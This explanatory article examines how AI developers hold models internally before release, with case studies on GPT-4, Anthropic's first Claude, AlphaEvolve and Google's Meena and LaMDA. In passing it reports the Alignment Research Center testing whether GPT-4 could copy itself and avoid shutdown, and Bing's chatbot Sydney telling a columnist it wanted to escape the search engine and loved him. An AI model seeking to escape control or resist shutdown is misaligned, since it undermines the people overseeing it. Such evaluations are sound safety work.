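# Frontier AI capabilities held internally before release and how they became known

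## What it means to hold back a capability, and how the delay is measured

AI companies usually have a working model for some time before anyone outside can use it. This may be a few weeks or most of a year, and some models are never released. Most of what outsiders know about the unreleased models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the best-known developers of frontier (most advanced) AI, comes from the companies or from people who work for them.

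Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers usually spend weeks or months testing and revising a model before releasing it. Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills that Anthropic used internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Such delays are hard to measure because a developer can be said to "have" a model at several different points in its development.

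### From pretraining to general availability

A model's training starts with pretraining, in which it learns from an immense quantity of text, images and other data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, says this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information, but it mostly continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions.

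Post-training makes the base model useful and safer. Developers train it further on chosen examples, then reward good answers and penalise bad ones, which is called reinforcement learning. They typically alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specifications, so post-training has no fixed length.

Frontier companies seldom publish how long they take to train and evaluate a model. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that documents its models in full, did so in *Olmo 3* (2025). About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of its largest model, with roughly 47 spent on pretraining and 9 on post-training. The team ran each post-training stage several times to find settings that worked. After the release, it continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days and published the improved model as Olmo 3.1. Because the model was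 already usable on day 56 but got better with more training, it is hard to say when it was finished. The same difficulty applies to frontier models, although they are much larger than Olmo and its day counts don't carry over to them.

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document Anthropic published to describe the model's tests, abilities and risks, gives the fullest account of the later steps for a frontier model. Anthropic took snapshots of the model during training and used a "helpful only" version, without safeguards, in some tests. Because early signs in training pointed to a very capable model, the company held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, to make sure the model would not damage internal systems, and on 24 February 2026 it gave staff an early version. Outside groups, including government organisations, also tested the model. Anthropic then let a small number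 of partners use it for cyber defence but did not put it on general sale.

That history contains three kinds of access. Internal deployment is the use of a model by the company's own staff for real work rather than testing. Limited release gives access to chosen customers, partners or testers. General availability begins when any member of the public, or any paying customer, can use the model. These can overlap with each other and with development. Anthropic's staff were already working with Mythos Preview while its development continued. Later, according to Anthropic's published risk report on the model, they used it heavily for coding and generating data while certain customers had access to it as a research preview and no one else did.

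Researchers define internal deployment differently. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same wording, and separates internal deployment from development, when a tool exists but does no work yet. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) deliberately drop the word "exclusively". Their definition depends on whether the model does privileged work, such as AI research or generating training data, which it can continue to do after customers get it. This definition is more practical for dating a delay, because staff start real work with a model on a particular day, and a later sale does not change that date.

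A fully trained model may not yet be usable by customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from the system built around it, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. The developer has to build that system and then find enough chips to run it for the public. So a researcher who recalls that "we had it in August" could mean a base model that only specialists could get answers from, a research version without safeguards, or something close to the eventual product.

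### Secret, known but closed, or public under another name

People accuse companies of sitting on a model in situations that have little in common.

Sometimes nobody outside the developer knows that a model exists, so outsiders cannot ask about it, test it or prepare for it. As far as the public record shows, Mythos Preview began this way.

Sometimes outsiders know about a model but cannot use it. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at gold-medal level. A month later, *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, noted that the model's release was still months away. In August 2026, Anthropic described "Model 2" in a risk report, a periodic document that assesses the risk from all its models. The model appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, but Anthropic had no plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic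 sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Sometimes the product is public but the company does not name the model inside it. A coding assistant can switch to a new model overnight, and its customers will notice only that it has improved. Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, expect companies to sell more high-level products, such as OpenAI's Deep Research, whose users cannot be quite sure what the model is doing. In such cases the public can already use the capability but doesn't know which model it comes from or how old that model is.

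A company can also release a model but hold back some of its capabilities. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a few trusted partners. Anthropic has therefore released the model to the public for writing and ordinary programming, but only to the partners for finding ways into other people's computers.

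### Counting the months

The delay can be divided into two periods. The quiet period runs from the first working internal version to the first public report of the model or its capability, and the waiting period runs from that report to general availability. Outsiders don't know there is anything to ask about until the waiting period begins, and even then they may have only a rumour to go on.

The measured delay depends heavily on the choice of dates. Suppose a company trains a model called Tern, and everything happens within one year.

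| Date | Event | Months since the end of pretraining | Months since first internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January | Pretraining ends | 0 | – |
| 15 March | Staff start real work with an early version | 2 | 0 |
| 15 April | A newspaper reports a rumour of a new model, citing two unnamed employees | 3 | 1 |
| 15 July | The company confirms that Tern exists | 6 | 4 |
| 15 September | Twenty partner firms get access | 8 | 6 |
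| 15 November | Anyone can pay to use it | 10 | 8 |

A spokesperson could correctly say that word of Tern got out one month after staff began using it, and a critic could correctly say that the company had Tern for ten months before the public did. If the version of 15 March counts as the first working one, the quiet period is one month and the waiting period is seven. But if the April article was too vague for any reader to tell Tern from any other project, the July confirmation is a better choice for the first report, and each period is four months.

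Published figures count the delay between different events. Buck and Anders give about seven months for OpenAI's GPT-4, counting from the end of pretraining to release. They also write that OpenAI kept its reasoning model o1 secret for ten months, but that count starts in November 2023, when the press reported on a project called Q*, and ends with o1's release in September 2024. If Q* and o1 were one line of work, the ten months cover the wait between the press reports and release, and leave out the earlier period when the work was not publicly known. For Mythos Preview, they give one month from internal deployment to the publication of test results, while Maheshwari and colleagues give at least six weeks from internal availability to the announcement. The shorter figure is probably loose rounding, but it reduces the delay by about a third.

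The capability lead is how much better a company's best internal model is than the best model the public can use. None of these intervals measures it, and a long delay can go with a small lead. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026), a newsletter commentary, discusses the two internal models in Anthropic's August 2026 report. Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic did not expect to deploy it widely. The company could keep Model 1 internal for years without it being ahead of Mythos 5. Model 2 was "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", but the improvement was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Because Mythos 5 is also closed to the public, the fairer comparison is with Fable 5. In the fields where Fable 5 refuses to help, the lead must have been larger than Zvi's quotation suggests.

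The lead can also change while the model remains internal. A rival's release shrinks it, and faster progress inside the company can widen it even if every delay stays the same length. Buck and Anders guess that working inside an AI company currently provides about as much useful information as seeing 2.5 months into the future. They add that far more could happen in two months once AI speeds up AI research.

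### Why companies wait

Companies hold models back mostly for ordinary reasons. Post-training may be incomplete, or a model may do badly in safety tests and need more work. A company may fear for its reputation if the model misbehaves in public, as with Google's chatbot LaMDA. Serving the model may also cost too much. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in August 2025 that the company had better models than GPT-5 but lacked the capacity to offer them. Companies may also want to keep information from rivals. Charnock and colleagues point out that disclosures about internal models can alert competitors to a new pretraining run well before release. Stix and colleagues expect companies to cut back outside access as their models become good enough to speed up AI research, since selling such a model would give competitors the same help. Finally, the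 company may not intend to sell the model, as with Model 2. Competition can also push companies to release sooner. Buck and Anders doubt that OpenAI could still hold back a leading model for seven months, unless some company pulled so far ahead that it no longer felt the pressure.

Outsiders often cannot tell which of these reasons applied. A product generates user reports, press coverage and independent analysis, but Kwon and Casper observe that internal use generates none of these. They conclude that information gets out only when the company chooses to disclose it, which is a little too strong, given how often employees talk to journalists. Mythos Preview is among the best-documented cases. Anthropic attributed the limited release to the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and noted that its safety policy had not required the restriction.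 Readers can compare that explanation with the published test results, but they cannot check whether a shortage of chips also contributed.

Employees' accounts can suggest why a model is being held back, but they don't prove it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who said that the power of AI was outrunning human control dangerously fast. This is good evidence that staff are worried, but weaker evidence of why a particular model has not been released, because the people who are worried may not be the ones who decide on releases.

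### Who knew, how, and what they had to gain

The dates and the reasons both come largely from interested parties. It therefore pays to ask of each piece of evidence who knew, how they knew, and what they had to gain by telling. The answers differ by type:

- Companies' later accounts come from people who built or tested the model and have the records. They usually speak after a launch, when a long spell of testing makes the company look careful.
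- Authors of research papers worked with the model directly and gain credit for what it can do. Former employees knew it at first hand until they left, and may have a grievance or a new venture.
- Unnamed insiders in press reports may have used the model or only heard colleagues talk about it. Readers can rarely tell which, and can only guess at the motive.
- Accidental exposure involves no decision to tell, so motive matters less. But a draft announcement or a stray model name is poor evidence of what the model can do.
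- Feats and incidents leave something that outsiders can examine, such as a proof or a damaged system. Companies gain from publicising a feat and very little from admitting an incident.
- Scheduled disclosures, such as risk reports, come from staff with full access to the model, writing to a timetable that the company did not choose for the occasion. The company still chooses much of the wording.

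Altman's remark about capacity is a fair test of these questions. He was in a position to know first-hand whether OpenAI had better models and lacked only the chips to run them. He made the remark at a dinner for journalists, where he also said to expect OpenAI to spend trillions of dollars on data centres. A reporter for the technology newsletter Platformer who attended described the dinner as damage control after GPT-5's rocky launch. The claim may have been true, but it would also have helped OpenAI recover from the launch and justify the spending.

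## Companies' own later accounts: GPT-4, the first Claude and AlphaEvolve

Altman gave no dates or documents to support his remark about models better than GPT-5. Companies sometimes provide both after releasing a model, but they choose which dates to give, and by then outsiders can no longer do anything about the delay. GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, is a good test of how reliable such accounts are, because dozens of outsiders had used the model in confidence before its release and several later described what they saw.

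### From the end of pretraining to the launch

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, which accompanied the model. OpenAI wrote there that GPT-4 "finished training in August of 2022". This must mean pretraining, because the company kept training the model for months afterward. Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, said in an interview for Kahn's *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'* (2023) that OpenAI spent about six months fine-tuning the model after pretraining.

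OpenAI says it was preparing the release from early August. That month it began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, for red teaming, which means attacking the model and looking for dangers. The experts had trouble getting useful results from the base model, so the findings in the card mostly concern GPT-4-early, a version tuned to follow instructions, with minimal safeguards.

One group of testers, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, checked whether GPT-4 could gather money, copy itself to new servers and avoid shutdown without human help, and found that it could not. The centre had access to several early versions but not the final one, which could take in more text at once and was better at solving some problems.

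Over the following months OpenAI retrained the model on what the testers had found. Human reviewers ranked its answers. A copy of GPT-4 also graded its refusals against written rules, so training rewarded the model for refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which ran on the older GPT-3.5, and according to Lowe some of its users' feedback went into GPT-4 as well. Staff ran adversarial tests on the launch version of GPT-4 on 10 March 2023. Four days later GPT-4 was available to anyone who paid for ChatGPT Plus.

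OpenAI still held back GPT-4's ability to interpret images. At first, only Be My Eyes, an app for people with impaired sight, could offer it to its users.

### Eight months or six

OpenAI has given two different lengths for this work. In the current system card, the company says it spent "six months on safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" partly because it feared an industry race. Readers who quoted the same sentence soon after the launch had "eight months".

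OpenAI changed the number quickly. Lowe already said six months on launch day, and OpenAI (2023) used the same figure on its product page. *If your AI model is going to sell, it has to be safe* (2023), a commentary from the same month, quotes six months from the technical documents. OpenAI also seems to have added a footnote when it changed the number, since the next footnote, on a different subject, moved from 25 to 26. In the new footnote, OpenAI explains that some safety work started even earlier, such as testing checkpoints (snapshots that developers save during training).

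Neither eight months nor six matches the calendar exactly. From early August to the launch on 14 March is a little over seven months, roughly the same as Buck and Anders's count. Eight months before the launch was mid-July, when the model was still in pretraining, and six months before was mid-September. The eight-month figure probably included the checkpoint tests and the six-month figure did not. The correction counts slightly in OpenAI's favour, since the longer figure would have made it look more careful, but it also shows how loosely the company was counting.

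### The people who had it early

Nathan Labenz received access to GPT-4 by email late one evening in August 2022, as a customer whose company, Waymark, already used OpenAI's models. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* (2023), he quotes the accompanying message, which encouraged customers to use the "private preview" to explore new products. Within hours he was using the model instead of a search engine. He then asked to join the red team and spent two months on it, working about 80 hours a week.

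Labenz describes a less impressive red team than OpenAI does. He counted about 30 participants, perhaps half of them active, and recalls little guidance from the company. OpenAI's figure is "more than 50", but both could be right, because Labenz left in the autumn and OpenAI may have kept recruiting. The Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023) describes 50 experts working over six months. One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, got the model to suggest a new nerve agent.

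Labenz also found that people nominally inside OpenAI could know less about GPT-4 than the company's customers did. Worried that OpenAI had no plan for controlling the model, he approached a board member. She had seen a demonstration and heard that GPT-4 was strong, but had never used it, more than two months after he first had. He says OpenAI then removed him from the red team for talking to outsiders. Labenz is the only source for the conversation and his removal, and he published his account in November 2023, when the board had just dismissed Altman and people wanted an explanation. The rest of his account is better supported, because he quotes messages he wrote at the time and had already discussed his testing two weeks after GPT-4's launch, in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*.

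Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, saw the model at about the same time. In mid-2022 he had challenged OpenAI to train an AI that could pass the American high-school Advanced Placement biology exam, and expected this to take two or three years. Gates writes in *The Age of AI has Begun* that he met the team again in September and watched the model answer 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly. An outside expert marked the whole exam, including six open-ended answers, and gave it a 5, the top grade. Gates was amazed that OpenAI had needed only a few months, but pretraining ended in August, so most of the work must have been under way when he set the challenge.

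Gates published the essay on 21 March 2023, a week after the launch (Prakash, 2023, *Bill Gates says the 'age of A.I. has begun'*). He calls the model only "GPT", and his date for seeing it may be slightly off. A book manuscript that became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI describes Altman demonstrating GPT-4 at a dinner at Gates's house on Wednesday 24 August 2022, to a small group that included Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. The manuscript was written with hindsight, because it refers to the forthcoming release of ChatGPT, which didn't appear until November. Gates may have seen the model twice, or one of the two accounts may be a week or more out. Either way, he saw it more than six months before the public did.

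Researchers at Microsoft had access to GPT-4 by September 2022. Will Knight reported in Wired in April 2023 that one of them, Sébastien Bubeck, began testing it that September, soon after getting early access. He and his colleagues published their results as *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* on 22 March 2023, eight days after the finished product went on sale to the public. The long paper covered a version that OpenAI was still developing when they tested it. They argued that the model could reasonably count as an early and incomplete form of general intelligence.

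It is harder to tell when Khan Academy, a nonprofit that teaches schoolchildren online, got access to GPT-4. Its founder, Sal Khan, told a conference audience that he had spotted the risk of cheating on the first weekend he had access. Fortune (2023) puts that weekend in 2022, and OpenAI gives the same year. Only *AI & GPT-4 Revolutionize Education With Sal Khan* (2023), a third party's summary of a podcast, names August, together with a six-month confidentiality agreement. Khan told Gizmodo around the launch that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had approached him nearly half a year earlier, before ChatGPT came out, which suggests about the end of September. They told him they wanted their AI to pass standardised exams, which sounds a lot like Gates's challenge.

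Khan Academy engineers helped fine-tune GPT-4, according to an episode of The Cognitive Revolution. Khan wrote in *Harnessing GPT-4 so that all students benefit* that he demonstrated a tutor built on the model to a handful of school administrators a few weeks before the launch. By then, one of the world's richest men had also seen GPT-4 at work. Labenz recalls that rumours about the model were everywhere in late 2022, but that none of the AI safety researchers he consulted had heard a credible summary of what it could do.

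### Bing and the rumours

Kahn wrote that people who followed AI had known for at least a year that OpenAI was working on something called GPT-4, so they were talking about the model before OpenAI had finished training it. Those rumours were too vague to mark the end of the quiet period. The first report that let outsiders recognise a working model was OpenAI's own announcement. Measured up to that announcement, the quiet period lasted about seven months. The waiting period was zero because the model went on sale the same day.

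The rumours were right that a large new model was coming but badly wrong about what it was. In January 2023 a chart circulating on social media showed GPT-4 with 100 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, against 175 billion for GPT-3. Altman dismissed it and said at the same event that people were "begging to be disappointed" because they expected artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI did not have. The correction was reasonable, but he gave no hint that GPT-4 had existed for five months or that Microsoft was about to put it into a search engine. The most accurate early report came from Andreas Braun, the chief technology officer of Microsoft Germany, who told an audience on 9 March that GPT-4 would arrive the following week and would handle more than text. He was right about the week, but he also mentioned video, which GPT-4 could not process.

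By then many people had used GPT-4 without being told. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, announced a chatbot for its search engine Bing on 7 February 2023 and let people in from a waiting list. According to Neowin, when asked what the chatbot ran on, Microsoft mentioned only its own Prometheus model and a "next-generation" model from OpenAI. On 14 March it confirmed that the model was GPT-4, which GeekWire reported people had largely assumed. The Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi wrote that anyone who had tried the Bing preview in the last five weeks had used an early version of GPT-4. Another copy of the announcement, Mehdi's *Confirmed*, gives six weeks, but five is correct because the preview opened exactly 35 days earlier. Microsoft all but removed the waiting list on 16 March, according to *Microsoft opens its Bing chatbot to basically everyone* (Morris, 2023).

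Some users in India may have used GPT-4 earlier. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported a complaint about a misbehaving chatbot named "Sidney", posted on a Microsoft forum on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT's release. Microsoft told Semafor in February 2023 that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using earlier models. This was accurate but incomplete. Years later, a New Yorker investigation reported that Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in Bing in India, without clearance from the board that it and OpenAI had set up to review models before release. According to Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, a Microsoft spokesman had earlier denied to the New York Times that the tests involved GPT-4, and the company confirmed that they did only after the investigation came out.

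Microsoft has written that the joint board did review GPT-4. Both accounts can be true if the review came after the Indian test. The 23 November complaint does not establish when that test began, because a user cannot tell which model is answering.

| Month | Work on GPT-4 | Outsiders who had seen or used it |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Pretraining ends; OpenAI starts recruiting testers | Labenz, as a customer; probably Gates |
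| September | Post-training and red teaming | Gates, by his own dating; Bubeck; perhaps Khan |
| October | Testers try a version with safeguards | Labenz, still on the red team |
| November | OpenAI releases ChatGPT on GPT-3.5 | Possibly Bing users in India |
| December and January | ChatGPT's users begin to supply feedback | Testers and partners |
| February 2023 | Microsoft adapts an early version for search | Bing users from the waiting list |
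| March | Adversarial tests on the 10th, launch on the 14th | Anyone willing to pay |

### Safety delay or unfinished product?

People who credit OpenAI with restraint say it had a powerful, usable model in August 2022 and spent half a year making it safe. Sceptics think OpenAI needed that time just to turn a base model into something fit to sell.

The early model was good. It earned a 5 in biology in front of Gates in September, and OpenAI reported the same grade for the launched model in March. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains why so little changed: the ability to pass exams came mainly from pretraining, and on multiple-choice questions the base model did as well on average as the post-trained one. OpenAI also thought the model was good enough to send to customers within weeks. Labenz told the company that he preferred it to seeing a human doctor, and at the end of his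 testing he supported a launch, although he did not think OpenAI had the model under control.

However, post-training matters least on exams. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, the base version of GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and the large improvement came with post-training. The refusals were also unfinished. Late in the project, OpenAI gave the red team a version it expected to refuse every category of unsafe request, but Labenz found that it would still answer a question about how to kill as many people as possible. Some of the feedback OpenAI used to fix such problems came from ChatGPT's users, so it did not exist before the end of November. The model on sale in March was therefore different from the one OpenAI had in the summer.

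The model changed while the Microsoft researchers were testing it. Over about a month they asked it three times to draw a unicorn by writing code, and each drawing was better than the last. Bubeck said in a talk in March 2023 that the unicorns later got worse, once OpenAI was training the model more heavily for safety. The example is small, but it is some of the best evidence that OpenAI gave up some capability for safety, since a company trying only to improve its product would have little reason to accept worse drawings.

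Both sides cite Bing as evidence. Within days of its launch, the chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him (Fortune, 2023). Mollman (2023) reported that the two-hour conversation left Roose "deeply unsettled". Sceptics can cite this as evidence that GPT-4 was not ready even in February. But Microsoft had customised an early version, and outsiders do not know how much of OpenAI's post-training that version had received, so Sydney is a poor guide to the best model OpenAI had internally that month.

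Bing is more useful as a comparison between two companies that both had GPT-4. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against moving too fast with an unreleased version. Microsoft went ahead and released it to the public five weeks before OpenAI did, or earlier still if the Indian test counts. So a less patient company could have released a product sooner, and it would have resembled Sydney, Bing's early chatbot.

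OpenAI also had a reason to hesitate that was unrelated to danger. When staff interviewed Labenz as a customer, they were unsure whether the model was good enough to catch on for office work, because its predecessors had not been. The testers might have been more satisfied if the six months had been spent mainly on looking for dangers. In a statement quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, the Alignment Research Center called the testing so far "insufficient for many reasons". OpenAI had also hired forecasters to estimate how the launch would affect the race between AI companies, and they predicted that waiting another six months would slow it. OpenAI launched anyway, though to its credit it published the prediction.

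On balance, the sceptics are closer to the truth about how most of the six months was spent. OpenAI could have sold a clever but reckless model in the autumn of 2022, and declining to do so was a real choice. But the same training made GPT-4 more truthful, more obedient and less dangerous, and OpenAI would have wanted the first two in any case. Lowe described the purpose of those months as making the model both safer and easier to use, and nobody has published a breakdown of the time spent on each. "Six months on safety research" is a fair description only if readers also give due weight to "iteration", the last word of OpenAI's sentence.

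### The first Claude

Anthropic makes a stronger claim about its first model, and outsiders have less evidence with which to check it. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay published on 8 March 2023, the company disclosed that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It wrote that it was now deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. Six days later, the day GPT-4 launched, Anthropic announced Claude and invited businesses to request access.

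Billy Perrigo gave a slightly different account in his May 2024 TIME profile of Anthropic. He wrote that the company finished training Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back to do more safety testing and to avoid setting off a race to build ever more powerful systems. The spring and summer dates are compatible if one refers to a first version and the other to a better one. The phrase "finished training" was just as vague for GPT-4. The reasons are compatible too, since Anthropic also expressed reluctance in the 2023 essay to speed up progress by showing off new capabilities. But by 2024 ChatGPT had become a sensation and Anthropic was selling itself as the careful alternative to OpenAI, so the story was more useful to the company than when it first told it.

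Some independent evidence supports the early date. In April 2022 Anthropic researchers published a paper on training a "helpful and harmless" assistant, with models of up to 52 billion parameters. The paper does not use the name Claude, but it showed readers that Anthropic had a working chat assistant seven months before ChatGPT. OpenAI certainly read it, because the GPT-4 technical report compares GPT-4 with Anthropic's model. Anthropic mainly kept the public from using the assistant, and did less to hide that it could build one.

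Anthropic's motive is harder to confirm. It had no product on the market in the spring of 2022, so it could hardly have released the model widely then even if it had wanted to. No outsider with the kind of access Labenz had to GPT-4 wrote about whether the model was fit for release. The main reason to believe Anthropic is that its account is partly unflattering for a company that sells AI, since it gave away a lead by waiting to deploy Claude until rivals had caught up.

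The length of the wait depends on which release is counted as the end of it. Quora, the question-and-answer site, opened its chatbot app Poe to iPhone users in early February 2023 and included Claude, so some of the public could talk to it roughly nine to eleven months after the spring of 2022. Anthropic first opened a website of its own to the general public in July 2023, when it released Claude 2, but only in the United States and Britain. Counting to that date adds five months, although by then people were using a newer model.

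### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve differs from the other two because Google DeepMind used its output long before describing the system. AlphaEvolve is an agent that improves computer programs. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a piece of code, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for the next round. AlphaEvolve therefore works only on problems where a computer can score the answer.

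Google announced AlphaEvolve on 14 May 2025. Among the results was a rule for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines across Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take more work even if half its processors are idle, and the new rule places jobs so that less capacity goes unused for this reason. Google said the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources and had been in production for over a year, which means it was in use by mid-May 2024. Google didn't explain why it waited to disclose the rule, and may have had only the ordinary reasons firms have for not publicising how they run their data centres.

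An earlier version of AlphaEvolve, with older models, must have found the scheduling rule a year before the announcement, because the accompanying paper describes a system that uses Gemini 2.0 models, which Google first released in December 2024. Outsiders already knew the general method from FunSearch, a predecessor that Google DeepMind published in December 2023. FunSearch evolved short programs in much the same way and did well at packing items into bins, a problem closely related to placing jobs on machines. Outsiders didn't know that within months of that paper Google was using the approach in one of the largest computer fleets in the world.

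Google announced AlphaEvolve without releasing it to the public, and invited selected academics to register for early access. Readers could check some of the mathematics. For example, Google published AlphaEvolve's procedure for multiplying two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969 requires. Outsiders cannot check the 0.7% figure, because only Google can measure its own data centres. The company has also not named the month in which the rule went live.

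## Published papers and former employees: Google's LaMDA

Google kept its data-centre rule to itself for about a year, but it publicised its chatbots while not letting the public use them. Its researchers published papers with test scores and sample conversations, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, demonstrated one chatbot on stage. The papers make the capability easy to date. The reasons for the delay are harder to establish, because accounts of them come mainly from former employees, some of whom left on bad terms, and from executives who have since had to explain why OpenAI released one first.

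### Meena

Around 2018 Daniel De Freitas, a Brazilian-born engineer who worked on YouTube, started an AI side project that became a chatbot. The fullest account of what followed is Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a March 2023 Wall Street Journal article that relies on current and former employees, many of them unnamed. Google first published work on the chatbot in January 2020, at most two years after a 2018 start, although the Journal wrote that the project stayed under wraps for years. The version Google described in 2020 was probably newer still, because it used a network design that Google researchers had published in 2019.

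*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) described the chatbot, named Meena, in detail. (Daniel Adiwardana is De Freitas, who used another of his surnames on the paper.) Meena had 2.6 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for OpenAI's GPT-2, and Google trained it for 30 days on 40 billion words of social media conversation.

The team had crowd workers chat with Meena about whatever they liked and mark whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The second mark helps identify programs that give generic replies. In a related test, a bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70% of the time but was never specific. Meena averaged 79% across the two marks, compared with 86% for people talking to each other and 56% for the best rivals, Mitsuku and Cleverbot.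 These marks are a poor guide to truth, since the workers judged facts only by common sense and the researchers left factual accuracy for later work.

The Journal's article begins with a chatbot that could improvise puns about cows and horses. Those puns had been public since January 2020 in the paper on the chatbot, Meena, which includes its lines about a cow that went to Harvard to study bovine sciences and horses that go to "Hayvard". The team also put conversations with Meena online, so outsiders had a fair idea of how well it could talk.

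Adiwardana and Luong (2020) announced the paper in a Google blog post, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, and wrote that Google was not releasing a demo because of challenges with safety and bias. They added that Google might release the model "in the coming months", but it never did. De Freitas, who published as Adiwardana, had therefore put his name to the refusal, although former colleagues remember him as one of the people pushing for a release. A post on a company blog gives the company's position, so it is weak evidence that he agreed.

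One of those colleagues, Gaurav Nemade, was the chatbot's first product manager and a co-author of the Meena paper. He told the Journal that the team wanted at least a limited release, like the one in which OpenAI gave researchers a version of GPT-2. Google's leaders refused on the grounds that Meena did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. Pichai had announced those principles in 2018, after staff protested against a military drone project. A Google spokesman told the Journal that the chatbot had been through many reviews, which had barred wider releases for various reasons.

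### LaMDA on stage and on paper

Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all modern language models, then joined the project. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA, for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. According to the Journal's sources, De Freitas and Shazeer asked Google to let outside researchers use it, to build it into the company's voice assistant, Google Assistant, and later to release a public demo. The Assistant team ran experiments with LaMDA, but executives did not go ahead with a public demo.

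Pichai unveiled LaMDA at Google's annual conference on 18 May 2021 by playing two recorded conversations, one in which it spoke as the dwarf planet Pluto and one as a paper plane (The Next Web, 2021). Researchers had prepared both only days before, after a last-minute demonstration to Pichai. Google discussed misuse, bias and factual errors at some length in the accompanying blog post, *LaMDA*, but offered nobody access. 9to5Google noted that LaMDA was not live in any product.

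If De Freitas and Shazeer had a working LaMDA when they first tried to add it to Assistant in 2020, it went undisclosed for somewhere between four and sixteen months. Readers of the Meena paper already knew that Google could build such a chatbot, though not how much better it had become.

Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues described the model in *LaMDA* (2022), eight months after its unveiling. The largest version had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena. LaMDA drafted several replies to each message, discarded those it rated unsafe and ranked the rest for quality. It could then check a draft with a search tool, a calculator and a translator. When one of the researchers asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA's first draft claimed that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró, although his main work came before her first solo exhibition. Its searches found nothing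 to support the claim, so it wrote instead that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement, and added a link.

Human raters found that 92.3% of LaMDA's replies made sense. This figure is not comparable to Meena's 79%, which also counts whether replies were specific. Among replies that made claims about the outside world, known sources supported 73.2%, and LaMDA gave a source in 65% of the cases that called for one. Raters found its replies more interesting than those crowd workers wrote to the same messages, though the researchers noted that the workers had not been paid to be witty.

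The researchers reported that LaMDA was still far behind people in safety and in sticking to facts that sources supported. When it played Mount Everest to teach facts about the mountain, raters could not trace the facts in about 30% of its replies. It sometimes promised to answer a question later, or made up details about the user. The team described the paper as a recipe for making LaMDAs and wrote that this was not the final version. Google Research's *LaMDA*, a blog post about the paper, called the fact-checking "very early work".

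A footnote in the paper lists De Freitas and Shazeer as having done their work "while at Google", and both had left by the time it appeared. The Journal reported that Pichai personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, without promising to release it. They left in late 2021 and in November incorporated Character, a company that lets people chat with imitations of famous figures such as Socrates. Shazeer said in a January 2023 interview that they thought they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

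### Lemoine's transcript and the Test Kitchen

Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, began talking to LaMDA in the autumn of 2021, according to PhilSTAR Life's *Google engineer put on leave* (2022). He was testing whether it showed prejudice, for instance against certain religions. He said in Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022) that he kept talking to it out of personal interest, and that one day it told him it had a soul. In June 2022 he published some of these conversations and claimed that LaMDA was sentient. Google put him on paid leave for breaching confidentiality and, according to the Journal, fired him later that year.

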